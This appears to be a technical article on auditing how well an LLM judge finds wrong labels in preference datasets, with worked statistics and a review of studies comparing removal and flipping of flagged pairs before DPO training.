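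A model's labels can look more accurate than they are if auditors build the reference labels from the model's own output. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) reports a precision of 95.9% for a model's labels, but treats the figure as an upper bound because the auditors built their reference labels this way.

Reading only flagged pairs doesn't give an error rate for the whole dataset. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used disagreement between models to flag questions in cybersecurity tests, and a GPT-5.4 checker found a wrong answer key in 23.8% of the flagged questions it examined. The study doesn't apply that figure to the full tests, because the flagged questions weren't a random sample.

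### A worked example

Suppose the judge flags 3,500 of 10,000 pairs. The team reads 200 flagged and 200 unflagged pairs and finds a clear winner in every one.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the dataset | 3,500 | 6,500 |
| Pairs read | 200 | 200 |
| Labels the readers found wrong | 116 | 16 |
| Share wrong | 58% | 8% |
| 95% confidence interval | 51–65% | 5–13% |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small proportions than the usual plus-or-minus formula. The first column gives the flag precision, and the second gives the error rate that would remain after removing every flagged pair.

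To estimate e and a for the whole dataset, the team has to weight each sample by its share of the dataset, W. Writing p for the share of wrong labels and n for the number of pairs read, with F for flagged and U for unflagged:

$$\hat e = W_F\,p_F + W_U\,p_U = 0.35 \times 0.58 + 0.65 \times 0.08 = 25.5\%$$

$$\hat a = W_F\,p_F + W_U\,(1-p_U) = 0.35 \times 0.58 + 0.65 \times 0.92 = 80.1\%$$

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{W_F^2\,p_F(1-p_F)}{n_F} + \frac{W_U^2\,p_U(1-p_U)}{n_U}} = 3.4 \text{ points for both}$$

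Without the weights, the 132 wrong labels among 400 pairs would suggest an error rate of 33%.

These numbers are precise enough to choose between flipping the flagged labels and removing the flagged pairs. Flipping starts to beat removal when flag precision reaches 70–75%, and the upper end of the interval is 65%, so the team should remove the pairs.

The share of wrong labels that the judge catches is harder to estimate precisely. The estimate is 0.203/0.255, or 80%, with an interval of about 71% to 86%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the 16 errors found among the unflagged pairs. If the team had read only 25 unflagged pairs, the estimate would have been 89% with one error found and 72% with three.

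Medical researchers have the same problem when few patients with a negative test get a biopsy. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, in which 75 patients with abnormal scans had biopsies, but only 40 of the 400 with normal scans did. The raw biopsy results suggest that the scan detects 91% of cancers, but weighting them to account for the patients who had no biopsy lowers this to 57%. The weighted figure depends on just five missed cancers, and would have been 77% with two or 87% with one. A cleaning audit similarly depends on the few wrong labels it finds among the unflagged pairs, so the team has to read more of those pairs the cleaner they seem to be.

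The audit also tests whether the judge shares the annotators' mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, the share of wrong labels the judge flags should equal the share of correct labels it leaves alone. Here both are 80%. In the earlier example, where the judge repeated half of the annotators' mistakes, it would have flagged 50% of the wrong labels and left 90% of the correct ones alone.

With these two rates, a team can also estimate the error rate of a later batch without a new audit. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction for imperfect tests. In terms of flags, it extends the earlier formula for e to judges whose two rates differ:

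$$\hat e = \frac{\text{flag rate} - (1 - q_0)}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here q₁ is the share of wrong labels that the judge flags, and q₀ is the share of correct labels that it does not flag. If the judge flags 30% of the next batch, the estimated error rate is 17%. This estimate is valid only if q₁ and q₀ are the same for that batch. For a judge with rates of 70% and 90%, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 human-labelled examples can give an interval less than ten points wide.

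### What can go wrong with the audit

Readers also make mistakes, and these distort the unflagged sample most. If 8% of its labels are wrong and readers misjudge 5% of all pairs, they will report about 12% wrong, because they will mark many correct labels as wrong. Each pair therefore needs two readers. At three minutes per reading, 800 readings take 40 hours and cost $360 at the $9 an hour assumed earlier, not counting the time to settle disagreements.

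Some pairs won't have a clear winner. The team should report the number of these pairs separately and calculate the estimates twice, counting their labels first as right and then as wrong. The two results may be far apart, since about a third of GPT-6 Astra's disputed labels had no clear answer when people reviewed them.

A team that plans to flip only the labels that the judge flags with high confidence needs to measure precision separately at each confidence level. It can sample from each level and weight the results as before. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that grouping a model's answers by stated confidence gave accurate overall estimates, even though the stated confidence was badly calibrated.

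When choosing a confidence threshold, using the pessimistic end of the interval is safer than using the point estimate. Li and colleagues needed a threshold for accepting JEV's verdict without querying GPT-6. With about 100 labelled examples, using the pessimistic end cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

### Planting errors on purpose

A quicker test is to take labels that people have verified, reverse some of them and count how many the judge flags. This only measures how often the judge agrees with the verified labels. The judge isn't shown the label, so reversing it can't change the verdict, and the judge flags a reversed label exactly when it prefers the response originally labeled as chosen.

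The test is still useful for checking the program, because a program with the response-order bug described earlier would catch only about half of the planted errors. The test is also more informative about a reward model trained on the dataset, because that model does learn from the reversed labels.

Planted errors are usually easier to catch than natural ones. In the earlier example with equal numbers of easy and hard pairs, the hard pairs contain 90% of the natural errors but only 37% of the correct labels. The judge was right on 95% of easy pairs and 65% of hard ones, so it would catch 84% of errors planted at random among the correct labels, but only 68% of the natural errors. If the verified labels used for planting came only from easy pairs, the judge would catch 95% of the planted errors.

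Judges struggle on close pairs. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding scientific figures as PowerPoint slides, the judge's choice matched people's about half the time when its scores were less than two points apart, and 87.0% of the time when they were more than ten points apart.

No study covered here compares planted and natural errors in preference pairs, but studies of other kinds of labels do. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, tested an error detector on image labels. When 20.3% of the labels were changed at random, it flagged 19.4% of the images, but with human labels, 16.5% of which were wrong, it flagged only 11.8%. When they moved labels between 1,000 species, the detector caught 97% of those moved to a random species but 49% of those moved to a related one.

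Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, found the same difference in text. Models gave random errors a distinctively high loss, but the losses for errors made by people overlapped with those for correct labels. Errors that many people shared were even harder to find. The researchers ranked words in tweets by how suspicious their labels looked, then checked as many of the top-ranked words as there were errors. This found 66% of the errors made by individual dissenting workers, and 48% of the errors where most of the crowd had contradicted the experts.

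Planted errors are also a poor way to choose between two judges, because they can hide differences between methods. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) reports that eight cleaning methods performed about equally well on planted errors and warns that this may not hold for real ones. In *NoisywikiHow* (2023), many training methods worked on planted errors but not on real ones.

A team can make the test more realistic by planting errors that people actually made. Chong and colleagues replace some final labels with labels from annotators who disagreed, or pick one annotator and restore all of that person's overruled labels. Both methods need several labels per pair, so they won't work on Anthropic-HH. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) instead reverses close comparisons more often than clear ones.

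### Looking at what the run changed

The audit measures average error, so it can miss damage to a small part of the dataset. A few comparisons using the stored results cover the whole dataset without more judge calls.

| What to compare | What a bad result looks like |
|---|---|
| Flag rate by topic, language, source model and annotator | One group has far more flags, but readers find its labels no worse |
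| Length of chosen and rejected responses, before and after | The chosen responses become longer relative to the rejected ones |
| Verdicts in the two response orders | Many flags appear in only one order, or the reversals cluster in one topic |
| Prompts lost through removal | A whole kind of request nearly disappears |
| Pairs the judge failed to score | The failures cluster in one kind of prompt |

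Flag rates in small groups vary by chance. If the overall rate is 35%, the rate for a topic with 400 pairs can easily differ from it by five points, and the rate for an annotator with 50 pairs by 13. When a larger group's rate stands out, the team should read a sample of its flagged pairs.

A change in length isn't proof of bias in the judge either, because the annotators may have favoured padding. But suppose the audit finds that 70% of flags are right when the judge prefers the shorter response, and only 45% when it prefers the longer one. The judge is then probably overrating length, and the team could keep the original labels in the second group.

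Removing any pairs loses some variety, so the fair comparison is with a random subset of the same size. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) kept only 1,871 of 54,236 pairs. The selected pairs covered 184 of 200 topic clusters, nearly as many as the 187 covered by the random subset. Their median length was 201, compared with 219 in the full dataset and 213 in the random subset.

Some of the pairs that a cleaning run removes are worth losing. Yeh and Li read 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 that a committee of reward models had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Some of the flagged pairs were labeled correctly, so flipping their labels would have added errors.

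The check should include a separate count of the pairs the judge failed to score. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had a language model classify 200 prompts. Its output was unusable for eight, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm.

### Controls for the training comparison

Training on fewer pairs changes a model's results, so an improvement after cleaning may not come from removing wrong labels. To check, the team needs a control model trained for the same number of steps after removing equally many pairs at random. Li, Fan and colleagues ran this control on images. Removing the flagged examples raised accuracy by an average of 11.5 points, while removing equally many at random changed it by between −1.7 and +1.8 points.

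Random selection can be a strong baseline, judging by the title of *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of choosing pairs for DPO. But in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), selecting pairs by how far they departed from a global consensus beat random subsets of the same size on average across countries.

A team that flips labels needs a different control, because flipping doesn't change the number of pairs. It can compare its model with one trained on the same pairs with their original labels, and with another trained after removing the flagged pairs. The second comparison shows whether flipping the labels helps more than removing the pairs.

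Each version also needs several training runs with different seeds, the numbers that fix random choices such as the order of the data. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a filter for reinforcement learning data gained one percentage point over six seeds (p = 0.033), but the gain was −0.04 points on 18 new seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two versions has a margin of error of about ±2.3 points with three runs of each, and about ±0.9 with ten.

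The randomly removed examples should also vary between runs. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found that changing which data were randomly selected moved scores about as much as changing the training seed.

The judge that cleaned the data shouldn't also evaluate the model trained on it. If the judge favours long answers, it would also reward the trained model for writing them. Yeh and Li used GPT-4o for both jobs, although they added a separate reward model. People should compare at least a sample of the responses themselves, since another language model may have the same bias. Chong and colleagues advise against using a model to clean test data for comparing models, because the corrections may favour models similar to the one that made them.

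### What to record and publish

Cleaning should never overwrite the original labels. The record kept beside them should include:

- the dataset's exact revision and a permanent identifier for each pair
- the judge's dated version, full prompt and settings, including reasoning effort
- the order of the responses in each call, the raw reply, both scores and any failure
- the original label, the flag and the action taken
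- each annotator's individual label, under a pseudonym
- the readers' audit labels, the sampling method and the training seeds

Dated versions matter because a provider may change or withdraw a model. Li and colleagues ran two of the Qwen models locally when they tested JEV, because their hosting provider didn't have them available. Users can't run a closed model locally, so if the provider changes or withdraws it, the saved replies may be the only evidence of what it did.

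Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, keep unusually detailed records of training on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They record the revision of each dataset and model, identify each prompt by a hash of its text, and use checksums to verify that later steps used the right files. They also state which software details they did not record for some early runs.

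Good records make a label reproducible but not necessarily correct. Lyu and Rahmani store a model's description of each prompt and response and then apply fixed rules to the description, so anyone can recompute the label without calling the model again. They point out that a wrong description will produce the same wrong label every time.

Publishing individual labels also helps other researchers. Jha couldn't use PRISM to compare groups of annotators because only one person rated each conversation. Yeh and Li couldn't measure how many wrong labels their methods caught or how many good ones they lost, and they call for a benchmark with partly verified labels. Publishing the audit labels for a few hundred carefully read pairs from each cleaning run could start to build that benchmark.

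## What happened to models trained on the cleaned data

Few studies have cleaned a dataset with a judge and then trained a model on the result. PrefCleanBench is the largest. In its main experiment, removing the pairs that GPT-4o flagged raised the trained model's score on three of the four datasets, while flipping their labels lowered it on all four. Other studies have found that flipping helps.

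### The PrefCleanBench results

Yeh and Li used Llama3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, for the main comparison. They trained it to imitate a dataset's chosen responses and then applied DPO, with one pass through the data in each stage. They did this for the original version of each dataset and for the versions that 13 cleaning methods produced. Two of the methods rely on GPT-4o as a judge, six on reward models, and five on simpler signs of quality, such as prompt complexity.

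They measured average reward and win-tie rate. The average reward is the mean score that a separate reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, gives to the trained model's responses. The win-tie rate is the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o judges the cleaned-data model's response to be at least as good as the response from a model trained on the uncleaned data.

The table shows average rewards, with win-tie rates in brackets. The committee consists of six public reward models and flags a pair when at least four score the rejected response higher than the chosen one.

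| Dataset | No cleaning | Judge, removal | Judge, flipping | Committee, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.001 | 6.113 (49.0%) | 5.766 (57.0%) | 7.287 (70.5%) |
| UltraFeedback | 4.109 | 4.189 (67.5%) | 3.991 (58.5%) | 4.253 (65.0%) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 | 6.928 (73.0%) | 5.745 (62.5%) | 8.478 (77.0%) |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 | 5.657 (47.0%) | 5.300 (51.5%) | 6.834 (75.0%) |

Removal by the committee gave the highest average reward of all 13 methods on every dataset. Removal by the judge did worst on HelpSteer2, as might be expected, since it is the smallest and most carefully labelled dataset.

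Yeh and Li also scored the same models with two other reward models, QRM and OffsetBias. Each reward model has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a column. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Dataset | Treatment of the judge's flags | QRM | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | No cleaning | 0.656 | −4.961 |
| | Removal | 0.670 | −4.934 |
| | Flipping | 0.649 | −5.021 |
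| UltraFeedback | No cleaning | 0.563 | −4.714 |
| | Removal | 0.558 | −4.712 |
| | Flipping | 0.552 | −4.783 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No cleaning | 0.670 | −6.424 |
| | Removal | 0.688 | −6.202 |
| | Flipping | 0.654 | −6.743 |
| HelpSteer2 | No cleaning | 0.730 | −3.889 |
| | Removal | 0.702 | −4.321 |
| | Flipping | 0.689 | −4.466 |

According to all three reward models, flipping made the model worse on every dataset, while removal helped on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF and hurt on HelpSteer2. The small gain from removal on UltraFeedback isn't consistent across the reward models, since QRM scores the cleaned model slightly lower and OffsetBias scores it practically the same.

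Removal also usually worked better than flipping with flagging methods other than the judge. Five of the flagging methods come in both a removal and a flipping version, which gives 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Removal led to the higher average reward in 16 of them.

### How Yeh and Li explain the results

They think flipping failed because it fixes only wrong labels, while removal also gets rid of pairs where both responses are harmful or the prompt is too vague to answer well.

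To find out why the judge did worse than the committee, Yeh and Li read 50 Anthropic-HH pairs that only the judge had flagged and 50 that only the committee had flagged. The judge and the committee usually disagreed when the responses were similar in quality. Yeh and Li single out pairs in which both responses are harmful. GPT-4o has to pick one response, and about half of these pairs stay in the dataset. The committee's votes on them tend to be mixed, which Yeh and Li say makes them more likely to be removed.

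The last step doesn't follow from the committee's rule. If six reward models voted at random on a pair, at least four would reject the label in 22 of 64 cases, or 34%. A single judge choosing at random would reject it 50% of the time. Mixed votes should therefore make the committee less likely than a single judge to reject a bad pair's label, unless the reward models all tend to score the chosen response low for some shared reason. Yeh and Li don't say how many of the 100 pairs contained two harmful responses, and they didn't train a model after removing only such pairs.

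A simpler possibility is that the committee's members were better at this task. They scored between 90.4% and 95.1% on RewardBench, compared with 86.7% for GPT-4o. Yeh and Li didn't test any member alone, so their results can't separate the benefit of having several raters from the benefit of having better ones. Having several raters isn't enough by itself, because when Yeh and Li removed a pair only if all six reward models rejected its label, the average reward fell below that of the model trained on uncleaned data for three of the four datasets.

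### Problems with the measurements

The win-tie rate counts every tie in favour of the cleaned data, so it can exceed 50% without any improvement. If two models are equally good and GPT-4o declares a tie on 20% of prompts, the rate will be 60%. Yeh and Li don't report ties separately. Across 13 methods and four datasets, 45 of the 52 win-tie rates are above 50%, but only 22 of the 52 average rewards are higher than those of the model trained on uncleaned data. On UltraFeedback, every method has a win-tie rate of at least 58%, even though ten of them lowered the average reward. GPT-4o and the reward model may score responses differently, but ties probably account for part of the gap.

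With 200 prompts, each rate also has a margin of error of about seven points, so the difference between flipping (57%) and removal (49%) on Anthropic-HH could easily be chance.

GPT-4o graded the responses with the same prompt it had used to clean the data, which should favour the two judge methods. This makes their weak results more convincing, such as removal by the judge getting less than 50% on two datasets. The reward-model scores may also favour the committee, because one of the additional evaluators, QRM, belongs to the same series as a committee member. But the committee also beat the judge on three of four datasets when GPT-4o did the grading. To check GPT-4o's grading, Yeh and Li had people compare 50 pairs of responses. They report high agreement but don't give the figure.

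A bigger weakness is that each average reward seems to come from a single training run, and Yeh and Li don't report variation between seeds. Another of their experiments gives an idea of the noise. They cleaned each dataset four times with a reward-gap method, removing a different share of the pairs each time.

| Share removed | Anthropic-HH | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.143 | 5.998 | 5.657 |
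| 20% | 5.931 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| 30% | 6.333 | 5.884 | 6.401 |
| 40% | 6.057 | 5.870 | 6.544 |

There's no obvious reason for the reward on Anthropic-HH to fall, rise and fall again as the share grows. If these swings are mostly noise, none of the judge's effects can be distinguished from it. Removal by the judge raised the reward by 0.11 on Anthropic-HH and 0.61 on PKU-SafeRLHF and lowered it by 0.85 on HelpSteer2, but each column contains a jump about as large or larger. Results from the extra reward models don't settle whether the swings are noise, because those models scored the same trained models. The committee's gains of 1.29 on Anthropic-HH and 2.16 on PKU-SafeRLHF are harder to attribute to noise.

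One result on PKU-SafeRLHF is especially strange. Removing only the pairs that all six reward models rejected cut the average reward from 6.318 to 3.273, but removing every pair that a majority rejected, which includes those pairs, raised it to 8.478. The two flipping versions scored 3.201 and 3.179. Perhaps training on this dataset tends to produce one of two behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests or going along with them, and small changes in the data determine which. This is a guess that could be tested with a few more seeds.

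The experiment also lacks a control that removes the same number of pairs at random, so some of the judge's gain could come from training for fewer steps. Two of the 13 methods keep about 6,000 prompts from each dataset, chosen for complexity or diversity without using the labels. On Anthropic-HH this discards well over 90% of the data, yet the average reward rose to 6.720 and 6.770, compared with 6.113 when the judge removed pairs. Both methods also beat the judge on PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. With one pass through the data, a smaller dataset means far fewer training steps, and that alone may have helped.

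On UltraFeedback, GPT-4 wrote the original labels, GPT-4o checked them, and GPT-4o graded the models trained on the result. The 67.5% win-tie rate may therefore only mean that the trained model's responses moved closer to what GPT models rate highly. The average reward hardly changed, which fits the earlier concern that a judge related to the original labeller will repeat its mistakes.

Yeh and Li repeated the committee's removal runs with seven other preference-training methods, and the average reward rose in 26 of 28 cases. With four other base models, it rose in 11 of 16, including every case on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF. These repetitions partly make up for the lack of runs with different random seeds. Yeh and Li didn't repeat the judge's runs, so the evidence on removal by a judge comes from one model and one run per dataset.

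### CHH-RLHF: a GPT-4 run that helped

Liu and colleagues, who built CHH-RLHF, trained two older models with DPO on Anthropic-HH before and after GPT-4 relabelled it. The reward model Starling-34B scored their responses. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Training data | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | Original | −10.3 | −10.0 | −10.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Cleaned | −9.5 | −9.7 | −9.4 |
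| LLaMA-7B | Original | −9.7 | −9.4 | −9.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | Cleaned | −8.9 | −9.0 | −9.0 |

All six scores improved by 0.3 to 0.8. For comparison, in a separate reinforcement learning experiment, replacing a reward model that was right 46% of the time with one that was right 72% of the time improved the mixed score by 0.8.

Cleaning removed under 5% of the training pairs and presumably flipped the labels on 29% of the rest, so this experiment mostly tested flipping. Its result is the opposite of what Yeh and Li found on the same dataset.

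The choice of evaluator may explain part of the difference. Starling-34B agreed with GPT-4's relabelled test sets more often than any other reward model that Liu and colleagues tried, so it would probably give higher scores to a model trained on GPT-4's labels. They found that its scores tracked human scores reasonably well, but they used human graders for their reinforcement learning experiments and not for this one. They report one score per model and dataset, with no margin of error, and they never trained on the relabelled pairs and the filtered pairs separately. They mention that training on clean data might make a model less robust, but they didn't test this.

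### Safety labels from a judge and from fixed rules

Lyu and Rahmani controlled the training better in an October 2026 experiment, though they compared two kinds of machine label and didn't clean human ones. They had Llama-3.3-70B label 443 pairs of responses, most of them to sensitive or sensitive-sounding requests, in two ways. As a judge, the model gave each response a verdict, such as "helpful compliance" or "justified refusal", and the response with the better verdict was labeled as preferred. In the rule-based version, the model only answered factual questions about the request and the response, such as what the topic was and whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions. Eight fixed rules then turned those answers into verdicts.

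The two sets of labels disagreed on 93 pairs, or 21%. Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma-4-12B with DPO on each set, using the same five seeds. They then counted refusals on 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

| Labels used for training | Refusals of safe prompts | Refusals of toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| Judge | 45.6% | 84.8% |
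| Rules, with the request described anew for each response | 44.6% | 85.1% |
| Rules, with one description of the request | 40.5% | 85.0% |

Training on the judge's labels did not measurably change how often the model refused safe prompts, but training on the final rule-based labels reduced those refusals by 4.7 points. The refusal rates from the two sets of labels differed by 5.1 points, with a 95% interval of 4.7 to 5.5. On toxic prompts, the difference was too small to detect.

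The third row suggests that the rules had little to do with the improvement. When the model described the request again for each response, the rules did only about one point better than the judge. Most of the improvement came when both responses shared a single description. In 291 of the 481 pairs that Lyu and Rahmani started from, the model had described the same request differently depending on the response it came with. A judge that assesses responses one at a time can make the same mistake, for instance by treating a question as more dangerous when a refusal follows it. Showing the judge both responses in one prompt might prevent this, but Lyu and Rahmani didn't test that format.

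They call the comparison exploratory because they designed it after seeing their main results. They used pairs selected for the rule-based method, which may favour that method. They identified refusals with a simple text pattern, so a response that didn't refuse could still be useless or harmful. The intervals account for differences between seeds but not for the choice of pairs or prompts. Even so, the experiment shows that changing the labels on fewer than 100 pairs can change a model's behaviour by far more than the difference between seeds, which was about 0.4 points.

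### Other recent experiments

In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for bad labels without asking a model for a verdict. GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each UltraFeedback prompt, and each response got a score for its similarity to that answer. They selected the 1% of the data where these scores agreed least with the recorded labels, and trained Llama-3-8B on it with either the original labels or labels based on the scores. The table shows how often the trained models beat GPT-3.5-Turbo on two sets of test questions. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no frozen reference model.

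| Training method and test | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, MT-Bench | 25.6% | 28.8% |
| DPO, Evol-Instruct | 24.3% | 24.8% |
| SimPO, MT-Bench | 30.9% | 28.1% |
| SimPO, Evol-Instruct | 22.7% | 23.9% |

Lee and colleagues write that the new labels consistently gave better results, but the third row contradicts this. When they repeated a different experiment with three seeds, MT-Bench win rates had a standard deviation of up to 2.8 points, so the changes in both MT-Bench rows could be noise.

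That repeated experiment is more informative about removal. The model trained on all of UltraFeedback won 18.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 13.2% for one trained on a random third and 8.8% for one trained on the third where the responses differed most in quality. Removal leaves a dataset with a larger share of easy pairs like those in the last group, so a model may lose more from the missing hard pairs than it gains from the cleaner labels. The result also shows that a smaller dataset isn't always better. UltraFeedback was the only dataset on which the label-blind methods in PrefCleanBench lowered the average reward.

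Much other recent work on noisy preferences, including Luo et al. and Cho et al., changes the training rather than the dataset. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a weight for each pair and tunes the weights against a second training objective. None of these experiments shows how a stronger judge would affect the results.

Nobody appears to have used a judge from 2026 to repeat the comparison between removal and flipping, so the negative results for flipping apply to GPT-4o. Going by the benchmark scores, a new judge should be much better at cleaning labels that depend on correctness, but may be only modestly better on ordinary chat.

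### Why flipping hurt here and helped elsewhere

The table compares the main flipping experiments. The last column gives the change relative to the original labels, except in the last row, where the change is relative to removal.

| Study | Who flagged the pairs | What the researchers trained | Effect of flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and Li | GPT-4o | Chat model | Average reward down 0.1 to 1.2 |
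| Yeh and Li | Majority of six reward models | Chat model | Up 1.0 on Anthropic-HH, down 0.1 to 3.1 on the others |
| Liu and colleagues (CHH-RLHF) | GPT-4, at least three votes in four | Chat models | Reward score up 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Xu and colleagues (RLTHF) | Reward model trained on the dataset | Chat model | Win rate up 4.7 points on Anthropic-HH, 0.8 on TL;DR |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten reward models trained on the dataset | Reward model | Higher accuracy |
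| Liu and colleagues (Skywork-Reward-V2) | Reward models and language models, guided by human labels | Reward model | Benchmark average up 2.8 points |

It matters which model flags the wrong labels, and RLTHF comes closest to a controlled test of this. Its run with labels from GPT-4o alone is in effect a flipping run, and on Anthropic-HH it did no better than the original labels, with a win rate of 49.2% against 51.0%. When Xu and colleagues had a reward model trained on the dataset choose which labels to flip, the win rate was 55.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the grading, so GPT-4o's poor result in PrefCleanBench wasn't just a quirk of that benchmark's evaluators.

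A reward model trained on the dataset may do better partly because it has learned what the annotators usually wanted, while GPT-4o follows its own criteria. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yeh and Li also flipped Anthropic-HH labels using eight models trained on the dataset, and the average reward fell from 6.001 to 5.248.

The quality of the original labels probably matters too, since flipping helps only when the flagger is more accurate than the labels. Anthropic-HH probably has the most wrong labels of the four datasets, and it is the only one where the committee's flips raised the average reward. This explanation is untested because none of these datasets has gold labels throughout.

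Results should also depend on how selectively labels are flipped. In PrefCleanBench, the judge flips a label whenever it scores the rejected response higher, even 8 against 7. Wang and colleagues flipped only the fifth of the pairs with the lowest reward gaps, and the Skywork-Reward-V2 team describes the flipped pairs in its 16-million-pair experiment as ones that had passed neither human nor language-model checks. The only direct test of selectivity found little effect. When Yeh and Li flipped only the labels that all six reward models rejected, instead of all those that a majority rejected, the average reward changed by less than 0.2 on every dataset. Nobody has tested whether a judge's flips work better when it must score the rejected response two or three points higher.

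The imitation stage may also explain why flipping works better for reward models, which don't write responses. Yeh and Li cleaned the data before that stage, so after a flip their model first learned to write responses that the annotators had rejected. No study covered here has tested this explanation by flipping labels only for DPO, and the committee's success with flipping on Anthropic-HH shows that imitation doesn't always prevent flipping from working.

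Finally, the studies measure different things. Wang and colleagues checked their reward models against the original validation labels, GPT-4's labels for the same pairs, and the pairs on which the two agreed. The models trained without flipping or smoothing did best on the original labels, so a developer who trusted those labels would have concluded that flipping did harm. The researchers attribute these models' higher scores to overfitting the noise. On the other two sets, the models trained on corrected or softened labels were steadier and better overall.

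Wang and colleagues then used the reward models for reinforcement learning, and GPT-4-turbo compared the resulting chat models. Their methods clearly improved responses to harmful prompts, with a smaller improvement on 100 ordinary requests. But one of the four methods also improved responses to harmful prompts while only adjusting the training loss and changing no labels, so the chat results can't be credited to flipping labels alone.

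The corrected labels in the flipped pairs probably contributed to Skywork-Reward-V2's improvement, beyond the effect of having more data. In an earlier experiment, Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs and saw no improvement over the model they started with. They measured improvement on benchmarks where a reward model ranks responses, so their results don't show whether a chat model trained directly on the flipped pairs would write better answers.
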